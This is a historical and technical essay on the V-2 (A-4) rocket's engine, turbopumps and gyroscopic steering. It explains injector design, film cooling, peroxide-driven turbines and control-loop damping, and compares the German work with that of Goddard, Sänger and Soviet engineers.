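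At that thrust the engine burnt around 1.4 kilograms of propellants a second, so each second of delay in lighting it left that much more mixture in and around the chamber. Alcohol mixed with liquid oxygen holds more energy than the same weight of TNT. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society blames such a delay for an explosion on 21 December 1932, which it says destroyed an A-1 rocket on its launch pad. Weebau's *Aggregate-1 (A-1)*, an enthusiast's page, dates the loss of a complete A-1 to 21 December 1933, during a test with the rocket held down, and suggests that oxygen had leaked into the structure. Dornberger, who was present in 1932, described only a test stand, so later accounts probably merged two accidents a year apart.

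The A-4 avoided this danger by starting gently. Perring explained that the crew let the propellants flow into the chamber by gravity, where a gunpowder igniter lit them. An observer checked that the fire was burning well before switching on the pumps. The engine then took about seven seconds to reach full power.

Von Braun did his doctoral research at Kummersdorf with Army money. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Von Braun (1912-1977)*, he studied how liquid propellants break up into droplets, burn and expand, at a time when only miniature engines had run on alcohol and liquid oxygen. He finished the thesis in 1934. But the group still worked largely by trial and error, and RussianSpaceWeb describes it testing many chamber shapes during 1933.

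Arthur Rudolph designed a regeneratively cooled engine for the A-1 and A-2 and placed it inside the alcohol tank, so that cold liquid surrounded it. The A-3's engine was five times as powerful and had a new injector based on a design by Walter Riedel. Oxygen sprayed outwards from a mushroom-shaped head in the middle and struck streams of alcohol from a surrounding ring. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society mentions unspecified engine problems on the A-3's four failed flights in December 1937, and says that the exhaust burnt away parts of the fins at high altitude, where thin air lets the jet spread. The A-5 used the same engine with a refined injector, which raised the thrust by only 2 per cent.

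An engine of this size could not drive the A-4, which needed nearly seventeen times as much thrust. The exhaust velocity was also too low, because much of the propellant burnt late or not at all.

### Thiel's short chamber

Walter Thiel, a chemist in his twenties with a doctorate from Breslau, took charge of engine research at Kummersdorf in the autumn of 1936. He concluded that poor combustion was wasting much of the propellants' energy. Earlier designers had given the propellants more time to burn by making the chamber longer. Thiel improved the spray so that the propellants burned faster, then shortened the chamber until it was nearly a sphere.

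Droplet size matters because a droplet's burning time grows with the square of its diameter, so a droplet half as wide burns in a quarter of the time. The A-4's chamber held about two-thirds of a kilogram of gas, and 130 kilograms passed through it every second, so the propellants had about five thousandths of a second to evaporate, mix and burn.

A rounder chamber also has less wall to cool. A sphere 0.95 metres across has a surface of 2.8 square metres. A tube half as wide would have to be 2.5 metres long to hold the same volume, and its surface would be 4.1 square metres. The gas would flow through the tube four times as fast and heat each square metre of wall about four times as strongly. A shorter chamber was lighter too, and it suited a rocket whose length Dornberger had limited to 42 feet.

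Thiel also raised the chamber pressure. Gas at a higher pressure can expand further in the nozzle and leave faster, but more gas passes through each square centimetre of the throat, which heats the throat more.

Professor Wewerka, of the technical university in Stuttgart, found that the nozzle's walls should open out at 15 degrees from the centre line, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society. The society also credits him with an ideal "expansion ratio" of about 0.75. This may be the pressure of the gas at the nozzle's mouth, in atmospheres, because the nozzle curve that Perring published implies almost exactly that pressure for an engine with the A-4's chamber pressure. It cannot be the area of the mouth divided by that of the throat, which was around 3. A nozzle with a mouth pressure of 0.75 atmospheres loses a little thrust on the ground and gains some higher up, in thinner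 air.

### Eighteen cups on one chamber

The new spray came partly from Gustav Schlick, a Dresden company that made spray nozzles for steam boilers and other equipment but had never worked on rockets. By 1937 it was helping Thiel's group design and test injectors. V2 Rocket History's *A close-up look at the V2 rocket engine's fuel injector inserts* describes each insert as a small threaded plug of copper alloy that set the alcohol spinning, so that it left the hole as a fine cone of mist. Thiel and Dornberger patented the swirl nozzle in 1938, claiming that it raised the chamber's performance by 30 per cent. The test data do not support this, and the engineers later removed many of the swirl inserts with little or no measurable loss.

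Because the inserts were threaded, an engineer could quickly swap one set for another and test again without rebuilding the head. By 1938–39 Thiel's group had an engine of 1,000 kilograms' thrust that contained most of the elements of the later A-4 injector. At least one of these engines exploded, and a fragment of its head was found decades later in a scrap pile at Peenemünde.

The group then had to burn 130 kilograms of propellants a second. A single injector for that flow would have been an entirely new device, and its sprays would have had to travel much further to meet. Thiel instead mounted many small injectors on one large chamber. A 1939 drawing shows nineteen, each in its own cup-shaped recess in the roof. The production engine had eighteen, with twelve in an outer ring, six in an inner ring and a fuel valve in the middle. Each cup handled about 7 kilograms of propellants a second,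 as much as the entire A-3 engine.

A brass rose at the centre of each cup sprayed oxygen through 120 holes, and the wall around it had 68 openings for alcohol. The whole engine therefore had 2,160 oxygen holes and 1,224 alcohol openings, matching the totals in Weebau's *A4/V2 Design & Tech Data*.

The cups also overheated. Tests on small engines showed that the lower part of a cup, nearest the fire, reached well over 700 °C before the end of a run. The copper-alloy inserts began to distort at about 600 °C and could fail completely above 800 °C. The engineers drilled four fine pores through the face of each lower insert, so that a little alcohol sprayed through and cooled it. The cold oxygen protected the row beside the oxygen rose, so those inserts needed no pores.

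The engineers fitted the outer cups with inserts that gave a smaller flow on the side facing the chamber wall, and tilted the cups inwards. Both changes moved the burning mixture towards the middle of the chamber, so the injector was part of the cooling system.

Thiel used small injectors mainly to avoid combustion instability, in which changes in pressure and changes in burning reinforce each other until the pressure swings violently. In one form, changes in chamber pressure disturb the flow of propellant. McCutcheon's *German V-2* gives an oxygen pressure of 254 pounds per square inch against 218 in the chamber, so a difference of only 36 pounds per square inch drove the oxygen in. If the chamber pressure briefly rose by a tenth, the oxygen flow would fall by more than a third. Burning would then weaken, the chamber pressure would drop and the oxygen would surge back in, and the cycle could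 repeat many times a second.

Another form of unsteady burning involves sound. A pressure wave crosses a chamber 0.95 metres wide in under a thousandth of a second, and propellants burn faster where the pressure is high. If the extra burning comes at the right moment, it strengthens each passing wave, as well-timed pushes raise a swing. The waves can then strip away the cooler layer of gas beside the wall and let the flame reach the metal. Cups with a spray pattern that had already produced steady burning in a small engine were a safer choice than a large new spray.

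V2 Rocket History dates the final pattern of inserts to September 1941, four years after work on the injector began. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society, drawing on the work of the historian J. D. Hunley, reports that the team had hoped to have a single large injector by then but could not perfect it in time for production.

Thiel's group expected years of tests with interchangeable inserts to teach them how to design a simpler injector. They learned which arrangements worked, but not precisely enough why. V2 Rocket History attributes part of this failure to the measurements. Engineers judged an injector by jet speed and chamber pressure, and their instruments could distinguish an injector with 40 openings from one with 45, but not one with 70 from one with 75.

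The eighteen cups were heavy and laborious to make. Some trial engines contained 1,224 separately machined inserts, though the production pattern replaced 24 of the 68 in each cup with plain drilled holes. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *The Redstone Engine* describes a postwar American successor to the A-4's engine with a simpler head, consisting of one flat injector plate, and a conical chamber. It had half the mass and produced 34 per cent more thrust. The Americans had a working German engine to start from, so their success does not prove that Thiel could have built such an engine in 1941. He had already chosen the option that would be ready sooner, and the first full flight came thirteen months after he fixed the design.

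### A film of alcohol, and water in the fuel

The jacket alone did not protect the throat. Breit and Winter (2024), in *Moritz Pöhlmann (1881-1964)*, report that the engine was well advanced by the summer of 1939 but still had serious cooling problems. That summer Pöhlmann, a 58-year-old refrigeration specialist, joined the Army's rocket group. Dornberger's memoir and other sources credit him with inventing film cooling, which Breit and Winter call a major breakthrough for cooling and stability.

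The Aircraft Engine Historical Society credits Thiel with combining film and regenerative cooling. This is compatible with crediting Pöhlmann if he supplied the idea and Thiel, as head of engine development, worked out how to apply it. Pöhlmann left Peenemünde on Army orders in mid-1943, and a military court convicted him in 1944, which may help explain why he is less well known. He was first only within the German programme, since Goddard already held patents on the method.

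Small pipes carried alcohol to four ring-shaped channels around the chamber and nozzle. The higher pressure in the fuel system pushed the alcohol through rows of fine holes in the inner wall. The gas stream then swept it along the wall, where it evaporated and formed a cooler layer between the flame and the steel.

About 3 per cent of the fuel, or 1.7 kilograms a second, cooled the wall this way. Evaporating that much alcohol and water takes about 2 megawatts, and heating the vapour to around 1,000 °C takes 3 or 4 more. Together, these are roughly half of the 10 megawatts the whole wall would otherwise have received. The engineers could also place the rings where the wall was hottest, whereas the flow through the jacket was the same everywhere.

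Perring's examination of captured engines is the best evidence that the cooling worked. He found that the inner skin had never been hotter than about 950 °C and saw no sign of distress in the metal. At that temperature mild steel is weak but still far from melting. The estimate for a throat without film cooling was about 200 °C higher, although such a rough calculation could easily be wrong by that much. The only trouble Perring noticed came from parts that expanded by different amounts as they heated, and the Germans had added loops to some pipes to let them flex.

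None of this required special metals. The British obtained a stray test rocket before any A-4 hit their country. Its engine had a light-alloy roof bolted to the chamber, while later engines were made entirely of welded mild steel.

The A-4 burnt 75 per cent alcohol and 25 per cent water, the same mixture as the A-1's engine. According to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society, the water made the burning smoother, lowered the temperature of the flame and helped the fuel to absorb heat in the jacket. Water takes up about two-thirds more heat per kilogram than alcohol for each degree of warming.

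In the discussion after Perring's talk, someone asked why the Germans had used such a low-energy fuel when weight mattered so much. The reply was that most fuels perform similarly in practice, and that the Germans had to dilute theirs to keep the temperature down. Petrol would have performed slightly better, but they were probably short of it.

The engine also ran with too little oxygen. Burning the alcohol completely would have taken about 91 kilograms of oxygen a second, but the pumps delivered 72, so the exhaust contained carbon monoxide and hydrogen from partly burnt fuel. These gases are lighter than carbon dioxide and steam, so they leave a nozzle faster at a given temperature. A moderate shortage of oxygen therefore cooled the engine with little loss of exhaust velocity. Oberth had used the same effect, to a much greater degree, in the hydrogen stage he designed on paper.

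### What the engine delivered, and the price of cooling it

The finished engine produced about 25 tonnes of thrust on the ground, at a chamber pressure of 14 to 15 atmospheres. McCutcheon gives its specific impulse as 203 seconds at sea level and 239 seconds in a vacuum, or exhaust velocities of about 1,990 and 2,340 metres per second. The vacuum figure is 18 per cent higher, as expected from the size of the nozzle. On the ground, air pressure at the nozzle's mouth reduces thrust by about 43 kilonewtons, which is 18 per cent of the ground thrust.

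The sea-level figure may be slightly high. McCutcheon's thrust of 55,000 pounds and flow of 286 pounds a second give a specific impulse of 192 seconds, and the German manual's figures give 198. Perring's 220 is higher because he assumed 60,000 pounds of thrust and a smaller flow. He also calculated a chamber pressure of about 300 pounds per square inch, or 20 atmospheres, from the nozzle's dimensions, assuming that the gas left the nozzle at exactly the pressure of the air at ground level. The German nozzle expanded the gas further than that, so a lower chamber pressure fits the same dimensions.

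Cooling reduced performance in several ways, and most of the losses can be estimated:

- The water made up a ninth of everything that passed through the engine, and heating it to the temperature of the flame absorbed about a seventh of the heat released. This lowered the exhaust velocity by at most 6 per cent, or nearly 50 kilometres of range. The true loss was smaller, perhaps half, because a hotter flame would have wasted more energy splitting molecules apart.
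- The film of alcohol was about 1.3 per cent of the total flow. Even if it had added nothing to the thrust, it would have cost only about 10 kilometres.
- The alcohol had to reach the engine at a higher pressure than the oxygen, mostly because it had to get through the jacket first. The extra pressure took about 50 of the turbine's 580 horsepower.

Film cooling reduced the A-4's range only slightly, and it made the rest of the design possible. Diluting the fuel reduced the range more. The rocket had enough spare range to absorb these losses, but not many more of the same kind.

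### Cooled engines in other countries

By 1941 engineers in at least three other countries had run cooled engines, all much smaller than the A-4's.

In 1933 Eugen Sänger, an engineer in Vienna, designed a rocket engine cooled by high-pressure liquid oxygen, according to a film in the CriticalPast archive. He first fired its successor on 15 March 1934, lighting it with a long pole much as the Germans had done in 1932. By 1935 he had an engine that circulated its own fuel around the chamber.

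The New Mexico Museum of Space History's *Eugen Sänger* puts this engine's exhaust velocity at 10,000 feet (about 3,050 metres) per second, 1.5 times the A-4's. The figure deserves caution, since the engines of the Moon rocket's first stage, which burnt similar propellants thirty years later, reached only about 2,600 metres per second at sea level. Sänger may have used a much higher chamber pressure than the A-4's, or he may have overestimated the velocity. His engines produced only tens of kilograms of thrust. The Austrian Defence Ministry had already rejected his proposal for a rocket bomber in February 1934 because it believed liquid-fuel engines would always be too explosive to use.

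Who first developed regenerative cooling remained an open question for decades. *The development of regeneratively cooled liquid fuel engines in Austria and Germany* (Engel and Sänger-Bredt, 1968) lists Sänger's methods among the probable firsts. Irene Sänger-Bredt was his widow, so she had a personal interest in the answer.

In the United States, James Wyld, a member of the American Rocket Society, ran a regeneratively cooled engine in December 1938. It produced about 90 pounds of thrust for roughly 13 seconds. Goddard relied more on film cooling. His engines ran for tens of seconds, but none had reached 1,000 pounds of thrust by 1941.

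**The Soviet Union.** Valentin Glushko's ORM-65 engine of 1936 burnt kerosene with nitric acid and produced up to about 175 kilograms of thrust for over a minute. After Friedrich Tsander, a founder of Soviet rocketry, died in 1933, his followers continued with other designs. *Experimental research and design planning in the field of liquid-propellant rocket engines* reviews their work from 1934 to 1944, including an alcohol and oxygen engine for rockets, a restartable version for rocket gliders, and an aircraft engine that burnt nitric acid and kerosene.

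The A-4's engine was about 140 times as powerful as the ORM-65 and about 600 times as powerful as Wyld's. But small engines are no easier to cool. At the same chamber pressure, a small engine's throat receives slightly more heat per square metre and has less coolant flowing past each centimetre of its circumference. Wyld and Glushko had shown that regenerative cooling worked, on budgets far smaller than the German Army's, but neither had yet had to mix more than 100 kilograms of propellants a second and keep them burning steadily.

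## Feeding the engine

The A-4's engine needed 130 kilograms (about 130 litres) of propellants a second, delivered at a pressure above the chamber's 15 atmospheres. Weebau gives the delivery pressures as 23 bar for the alcohol and 17.5 bar for the oxygen (a bar is nearly an atmosphere).

### What pressure feed would have cost

The Army's earlier rockets, from the A-1 to the A-5, used pressure feed, which needs no moving parts except valves. The A-2 stored its nitrogen in a heavy pressure tank. According to Zak, the engineers of the A-3 instead put liquid nitrogen inside the oxygen tank and boiled it off with an immersion heater. The A-5 kept this system.

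Suppose the A-4 had used this method, with both tanks at 20 bar, about midway between the two delivery pressures. Its liquids filled about 8.7 cubic metres. A long cylindrical tank of volume V, holding a pressure p, needs metal weighing about 2pVρ/σ, where ρ is the density of the metal and σ the stress it can safely bear. For a welded light alloy, 2,700 kilograms per cubic metre and 110 megapascals are plausible values, which gives

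2 × 2,000,000 × 8.7 × 2,700 / 110,000,000 ≈ 850 kilograms

The tank walls would have been about 14 millimetres thick, compared with an average of about 2 millimetres in the real tanks. Steel would have saved no weight, because it is about three times as strong but also three times as dense.

Filling 8.7 cubic metres with nitrogen at 20 bar and room temperature also takes about 200 kilograms of gas, and steel bottles to store it at 200 bar would add around 600 kilograms. The table compares the two systems. The German manual gives only a combined weight of 931 kilograms for the engine, pumps and steam plant, so the table assigns half of that to the pumps and steam plant, which is probably too much and so favours pressure feed.

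| Part | With pumps (kg) | With pressure feed (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Propellant tanks | 197 | 850 |
| Pumps, turbine and steam plant | 465 | 0 |
| Chemicals for the steam plant | 188 | 0 |
| Nitrogen bottles | 0 | 600 |
| Nitrogen | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 1,650 |

The pressure-fed rocket would have weighed about 800 kilograms more at launch. At cut-off it would have weighed about 950 kilograms more, because its nitrogen would have stayed on board, whereas the turbine discharged its steam. By the rocket equation, the extra mass would have lowered the final speed by about 270 metres per second. Without air resistance, the range would have fallen from about 280 kilometres to about 200, well short of the 251 Dornberger had asked for.

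A designer could have tried to recover some of this loss by using the 14-millimetre walls as the rocket's body, which would have saved the outer shell of about 400 kilograms. But light alloys lose most of their strength well below the 600 °C that the A-4's skin reached. Liquid nitrogen would have removed the need for the bottles, but boiling and warming 200 kilograms of it in 65 seconds takes about 1.3 megawatts, far more than a battery-powered heater could have supplied.

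Lowering the chamber pressure would not have helped much either. At half the pressure, the tanks, bottles and gas would have weighed about half as much. But the exhaust would have expanded less before it met the outside air, and its velocity at ground level would have dropped by about 11 per cent. The rocket would have lost about as much speed from the slower exhaust as it gained from the lighter tanks.

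Size had little to do with this, as the A-3 carried roughly the same extra tank weight per kilogram of propellant as a pressure-fed A-4 would have. It could accept that weight because it carried no warhead and had no target to reach. The A-5 flew about 18 kilometres, which would take a speed of only some 420 metres per second without air resistance. It was built to test steering, and a pump would have been one more thing that could fail.

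### Five hundred and eighty horsepower

The power needed to pump a liquid is the volume moved each second multiplied by the rise in pressure. If both liquids reached the pumps at about 2 bar, the sum for the A-4 is:

- alcohol: 0.067 cubic metres a second × 21 bar ≈ 142 kilowatts;
- oxygen: 0.063 cubic metres a second × 15.5 bar ≈ 98 kilowatts.

Together the pumps delivered 240 kilowatts, or about 320 horsepower. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 Rocket* gives the turbine's output as 580 horsepower at about 3,800 revolutions per minute. The pumps therefore turned about 55 per cent of the turbine's work into pressure and lost the rest to friction and leakage. Perring's slightly different measurements, a flow of 125 kilograms a second at 24 bar, imply about 370 horsepower and an efficiency of 64 per cent. Both efficiencies are reasonable for a centrifugal pump.

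In such a pump, liquid enters at the middle of a spinning wheel, the impeller, whose vanes fling it outwards. A spiral casing then slows the liquid, turning its speed into pressure. The pressure rise is roughly half the liquid's density times the square of the rim speed. The alcohol pump therefore needed a rim speed of about 70 metres per second, which an impeller 35 centimetres across reaches at 3,800 revolutions per minute. Liquid oxygen is denser, so its impeller needed to be only about 26 centimetres across. Perring saw this difference in the captured pumps and gave the same explanation.

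Ordinary metal wheels could withstand these modest speeds. The A-4's builders had a harder time finding something light to turn the pumps. An aircraft engine of that power is heavy and needs air, which runs out as the rocket climbs. A turbine needs only a supply of hot gas, but the gas in the A-4's combustion chamber would have destroyed the blades.

### Steam without a boiler

Hellmuth Walter, an engineer who wanted to make submarines faster, had a suitable source of gas: hydrogen peroxide. Its molecule is a water molecule with an extra oxygen atom. When it touches the right catalyst, it breaks down into water and oxygen and gives off enough heat to boil the water. Nothing burns, so the reaction needs no air.

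Walter recalled in *Experiences with the Application of Hydrogen Peroxide for Production of Power* that he wrote to a chemical works in Munich in April 1933 to ask whether concentrated peroxide was stable or explosive. At first the company could offer only 60 per cent strength. The German Navy became interested but wanted proof of safety, so a state laboratory in Berlin set off a strong detonator in 80 per cent peroxide inside a thick lead cylinder. The hole in the lead grew no larger than it did in the same test with water. Walter founded his own company on 1 July 1935, and early in 1937 he measured 4,000 horsepower from a turbine plant running on peroxide, seven times what the A-4 would need.

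The temperature of the steam depends almost entirely on the strength of the solution. A kilogram of 80 per cent peroxide releases about 2.3 megajoules. About 1.6 megajoules heat and boil the water, and the rest heats the mixture of steam and oxygen to between 400 and 500 °C. Walter's figure was about 450 °C. According to All World Wars' *Hydrogen Peroxide*, the method's main advantage over a boiler is that the steam cannot get too hot as long as the strength of the solution stays the same, and the plant is also smaller, lighter and simpler.

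The strength of the A-4's peroxide is uncertain. Schulze gives 80 per cent and the Aircraft Engine Historical Society gives 85. Each extra percentage point makes the steam about 25 degrees hotter, so the steam temperature of 420 °C that Perring reported fits the lower figure much better.

In the A-4, compressed nitrogen pushed the peroxide and a permanganate solution, the catalyst, into a mixing vessel, and the resulting steam flowed to the turbine through a pipe wrapped in asbestos. The rocket still used pressure feed, but now to empty a 130-litre tank, while the main tanks held about 8,700 litres.

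The steam left the turbine's nozzles at perhaps 1,000 metres per second. A single row of blades takes the most energy from a jet when it moves at about half the jet's speed, and no wheel turning at the pumps' speed could come close to that. The builders therefore used a Curtis wheel, a design common in industrial steam turbines. The steam strikes one moving row of blades, a fixed row redirects it, and it then strikes a second moving row on the same wheel. Even so, the turbine probably captured less than a third of the steam's energy. The engineers could accept this waste because the wheel drove both pumps directly, without gears, and the whole supply of chemicals weighed less than 200 kilograms.

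### Liquid oxygen beside a hot turbine

The turbine sat on the shaft between the alcohol pump and the oxygen pump. The oxygen was at −183 °C, and the steam, less than a metre away, was at about 400 °C. From room temperature, a steel part 30 centimetres long shrinks by about half a millimetre when cooled to −183 °C and grows by about 1.5 millimetres when heated to 400 °C. Parts bolted together therefore pulled each other out of shape as their temperatures changed, and the Aircraft Engine Historical Society lists warping among the main difficulties. The finished unit had a flexible coupling between the turbine and the oxygen pump, which allowed their shafts to move slightly out of line.

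Steam, alcohol and oxygen also had to stay apart. Since no seal around a spinning shaft is perfect, each pump had a drain that carried leaks overboard before they could mix.

Liquid oxygen also reacts violently with oil and grease, and under pressure even a fingerprint could cause an explosion. The engineers had to develop new seals and cleaning procedures. They could not lubricate the oxygen pump's bearings in the normal way, so they lubricated each pump with the liquid it was pumping, using ball bearings for the alcohol and plain bearings for the oxygen. Peroxide also reacted with grease. In Walter's 4,000-horsepower plant, the packing around a pump shaft was too tight and grew hot, which let peroxide react with the grease, and the packing blew out several times. He switched to a grease of paraffin and talc and later to rubber sealing rings.

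A pump lowers the pressure at its inlet as it draws liquid in. If the pressure falls below the point at which the liquid boils, bubbles form and then collapse further on, making the flow uneven. This is called cavitation. Liquid oxygen in an open tank is already at its boiling point, so even a small drop in pressure can cause it. The designers had to raise the tank pressure slightly and shape the pump passages so that the liquid did not speed up too suddenly.

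Perring described how the designers kept the tanks under pressure. A pipe from near the nose let the oncoming air press on the alcohol. High up, where the air was too thin for this, a valve closed the pipe and bottled nitrogen supplied the pressure. The designers kept other gases out of the oxygen tank for fear of an explosion. Instead, they sent a little liquid oxygen through a coil heated by the turbine's exhaust and fed the vapour back into the tank. This light pressure also stopped the thin tanks from collapsing as they emptied.

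**Starting and stopping.** The crew watched the gravity-fed flame for three seconds before switching on the pumps, according to Weebau, while the engine produced about 3 tons of thrust. With only the smaller of two peroxide valves open, the turbine then ran slowly and the engine produced 8 tons, rising to 25 with both open. V2 Rocket History's *A4 / V2 Rocket in detail* explains that the engine dropped back to 8 tons at the end of the burn, which made it easier to stop at the right speed. Commercial valves were too heavy and could not withstand these liquids and pressures, so Peenemünde set up a laboratory to develop its own.

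A turbine that suddenly has no liquid to pump speeds up and can burst, so a sensor on the alcohol pump shut the engine down above 5,000 revolutions per minute. Perring's figure of 5,000 for the normal speed is therefore unlikely, and the 3,800 in the other accounts is more plausible.

Both pumps turned on the same shaft, so the engineers could not correct the mixture by changing the speed of only one. Because the castings varied slightly, the builders ran every pump on a test stand and then fitted its outlets with rings whose holes were sized to bring the two flows into proportion.

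### What the pump maker already knew

Von Braun began looking for a pump maker in mid-1935, more than half a year before Dornberger set the requirement for the A-4. He chose Klein, Schanzlin & Becker (KSB), a Frankenthal company that made centrifugal pumps for firefighting, to supply the pumps and Walter's new company to supply the turbine. After both delivered their first equipment, the engineers at Peenemünde had to make it work together.

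KSB contributed design expertise as well as a workshop. V2 Rocket History points out that the A-4's pump has the same spiral casings and the same kind of half-flexible shaft coupling as the company's industrial pumps. A belt-driven KSB pump from the early twentieth century already seems to have had channels that fed its bearings continuously. Continuous feeding was a convenience in a fire pump, but in an oxygen pump it solved a problem that could destroy the rocket.

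Some of the work could almost be done by adapting an existing product. A drawing from October 1940 shows a proposal by Oddesse, KSB's sister company, to put two pumps on one shaft in a variant of Oddesse's high-pressure fire pump. KSB's preliminary drawing of 1941 has many features of the final unit, and a full cross-section dates from September 1942, a month before the first full flight.

V2 Rocket History says that the turbopump took seven years to develop, which is right if one counts from the first enquiries in 1935 to the flights of 1942. The work was probably uneven, though. If engineers were still considering a modified fire pump in late 1940, much of the final design dates from the last two years. Thiel's large chamber also took its final form in 1941, and nobody could properly test a pump of this size without an engine that could burn the propellant it delivered.

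The designers therefore took the main shapes, and the rules for calculating them, from fire pumps and steam turbines. The makers of those machines had no experience of liquid oxygen next to steam, and little reason to save weight. Because the A-4's pump had only to survive its tests and then run for about a minute, rather than work for years like a fire pump, its designers could accept thin castings and bearings that would soon have worn out.

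Thin castings carry risks, and a drawing of the oxygen pump's casing marks the places that inspectors had to X-ray before use. V2 Rocket History found that revisions to the turbopump became more frequent between August 1943 and late 1944, as the rocket went into production, so the design that flew in October 1942 was evidently far from finished.

How often the pump itself failed is unclear. The first complete A-4 blew up during an engine test on 18 March 1942, but neither Schulze nor Perring names the cause. Dornberger later traced some failures to fittings in the propellant pipes that vibration had shaken loose. He also said that the group usually did not know what had gone wrong, since it had no radio measurements from rockets in flight before the end of 1943.

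### Goddard's pumps

Goddard turned to pumps three years after von Braun. The last rocket in his pressure-fed series flew on 9 August 1938, and Astronautix's *Chronology* reports that he thought pumps essential for very high altitudes. That autumn he and his small team in Roswell, New Mexico, ran more than twenty tests on five models of small high-speed centrifugal pump.

He then worked in stages, according to Clark University's *The Goddard Rocket Film Reels*. Four pump tests, beginning on 6 January 1939, convinced him to drive the turbines with gas from a small separate chamber, a gas generator. He tested the generator eight times. From test 13 onwards he built the pumps, turbines and engine into complete rockets, and he tested 24 of these on the stand or in flight, the last on 10 October 1941. Some of these flew, so Goddard flew a rocket with pumps before the Germans, whose first A-4 left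 the ground in June 1942.

According to Astronautix's *Goddard P-C*, the rockets were nearly 22 feet (6.7 metres) long and weighed 190 to 240 pounds empty. They carried about 140 pounds of liquid oxygen and 112 pounds of petrol, giving them a mass ratio of 2.0 to 2.3, better than the A-3's probable 1.8. The engine produced 310 kilograms of thrust, one-eightieth of the A-4's.

The smaller scale made the pumps harder to build in some ways. A pump's pressure depends on the speed of its impeller's rim, so an impeller 5 centimetres across would have to turn at about 27,000 revolutions per minute to match the pressure of the A-4's alcohol pump. The gaps between wheel and casing also do not shrink in proportion, so a larger share of the liquid leaks back through them. But the pumps needed little power. At an exhaust velocity of 1,700 metres per second, Goddard's engine burnt about 1.8 kilograms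 of propellants a second, and raising them to 20 atmospheres takes about 5 horsepower before losses.

In theory, a rocket with these weights and this thrust should reach about 600 metres per second, ignoring air resistance, and climb well past 10 kilometres. None of Goddard's rockets, with or without pumps, rose above about 2.6 kilometres. His pumps worked well enough to fly, but the rockets that used them never came close to the performance that justified using pumps.

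## Keeping the rocket pointed in the right direction

At full power the A-4's engine produced thrust of about twice the rocket's weight, so the rocket gained speed no faster than a dropped stone. For the first few seconds it moved too slowly for its fins to keep it straight. When the tail swings out of line, air strikes the fins at an angle and pushes the tail back, with a force that grows with the square of the speed.

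The table covers the first ten seconds of an A-4's flight in a side wind of 5 metres per second, a gentle breeze. The last column shows how far the rocket would tip if its thrust passed one centimetre to the side of its centre of mass and nothing corrected the error. That calculation treats the rocket as a uniform rod 14 metres long.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Angle between the rocket's path and the oncoming air | Push on a fin at a given angle, compared with 300 m/s | Tilt from off-centre thrust |
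|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 28° | 0.1% | 0.3° |
| 3 | 28 | 10° | 0.9% | 3° |
| 5 | 48 | 6° | 3% | 8° |
| 10 | 102 | 3° | 12% | 33° |

In the first seconds the fins even do some harm, because they turn the rocket towards the wind and away from the vertical. Otto Müller, who had worked on the A-4's control system, wrote in *The control system of the V-2 rocket* (1956) that the rocket could have turned through 90 degrees before rudders in the airstream produced enough force to counter the wind and the uneven thrust. The off-centre thrust in the table would turn the rocket that far by itself in about 16 seconds.

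A launch tower can hold a rocket straight while it gains speed. The Army launched its two A-2s from guide towers in 1934, according to Fritz Mueller's *A History of Inertial Guidance*. But a tower that released the A-4 at 100 metres per second would have been nearly 500 metres tall. Otto Müller added that a sloping ramp for a 12.5-tonne rocket would have been too heavy. The A-4 therefore stood upright on its launch table without a guide and had to steer itself from the start.

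### A wheel that resists, and a wheel that measures

A rifle keeps a bullet straight by spinning it, but spinning a liquid-fuel rocket would have flung the propellants against the tank walls and disturbed their flow to the engine. The Army's first rockets instead carried a heavy flywheel fixed rigidly to the body. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a ground supply was to spin the A-1's wheel up to 9,000 revolutions per minute before launch, after which the wheel would coast.

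Such a wheel slows the effect of a sideways push without cancelling it, and makes the rocket turn at right angles to the push. If all 41 kilograms of the A-1's gyroscope assembly were in a wheel with a 12-centimetre radius, and the thrust passed 2 millimetres off centre, the rocket would turn at about 1.2 degrees a second, or nearly 20 degrees by the end of its 16-second burn. Holding an A-4 to the same rate of turn with its thrust one centimetre off centre would take about 400 times as much spin.

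Fritz Mueller called the A-2's method brute force and its need for a large wheel one of its severe shortcomings. A small wheel can instead serve as a measuring instrument, while something else turns the rocket. Like the chamber Tsiolkovskiy sketched in 1903, a wheel that hangs freely in rings keeps its direction while the rocket turns around it. This is called a free gyroscope, and the angle between its axis and the rocket shows how far the rocket has turned.

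The rocket can turn in three ways. Pitch tips it forwards or backwards along its course, yaw swings it left or right, and roll turns it about its long axis. A free gyroscope cannot detect rotation about the axis of its own wheel, so one gyroscope can measure at most two of these movements. Roll needs correcting even though it does not change where the nose points, because after a quarter turn the vanes meant to correct yaw would change pitch instead.

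### Why a correction needs damping

Each of the three movements needs its own control loop. On the A-4, a loop worked as follows:

1. A gyroscope measured the error, and a sliding electrical contact attached to it turned the angle into a voltage.
2. A network of resistors and capacitors reshaped this voltage.
3. An amplifier strengthened the signal.
4. A servo, in this case a small hydraulic motor, turned a vane.
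5. The vane deflected part of the exhaust, which pushed the tail sideways and turned the rocket.

The gyroscope then measured the new angle, and the process continued.

The vanes can cancel the one-centimetre error in the table with a sideways force of about 400 newtons, less than a fifth of one per cent of the thrust, but applying that force at the right time is difficult.

Let φ be the error in angle and β the angle of the vane, and let b be the angular acceleration the vane produces for each degree it turns. If the vane simply follows the error, then β = a₀φ, where a₀ is a constant, and the rocket obeys

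φ″ = −a₀b φ

Each prime mark stands for a rate of change, so φ′ is the rate of turn and φ″ is the angular acceleration. This is the equation of a pendulum without friction. The rocket swings back to the correct heading, but it is still turning when it gets there, so it swings just as far the other way.

In a real rocket the swings grow, because a servo takes time to move. If the vane lags behind by a short time τ, it responds to where the rocket was a moment ago, which is roughly φ − τφ′. The equation becomes

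φ″ = −a₀b φ + a₀bτ φ′

The last term pushes the rocket in whichever direction it is already turning. If a swing takes four seconds and the lag is a fifth of a second, each swing is about 2.7 times as wide as the one before. An error of 3 degrees grows to about 22 degrees in eight seconds.

The cure is to make the vane respond to the rate of turn as well. With β = a₀φ + a₁φ′, and ignoring the much smaller effect of the lag on the new term, the equation is

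φ″ = −a₀b φ − b(a₁ − a₀τ) φ′

The swings now die away if a₁ is greater than a₀τ, so a slower servo needs a stronger rate signal. Ulmann's *Von der Raketensteuerung zum Analogrechner*, a German lecture on the A-4's electronics, illustrates the effect of the rate signal with a diagram from 1945. Under purely proportional control, the oscillation builds up until it can break the rocket apart. With the rate term, which Tsiolkovskiy's sketch lacked, it quickly fades.

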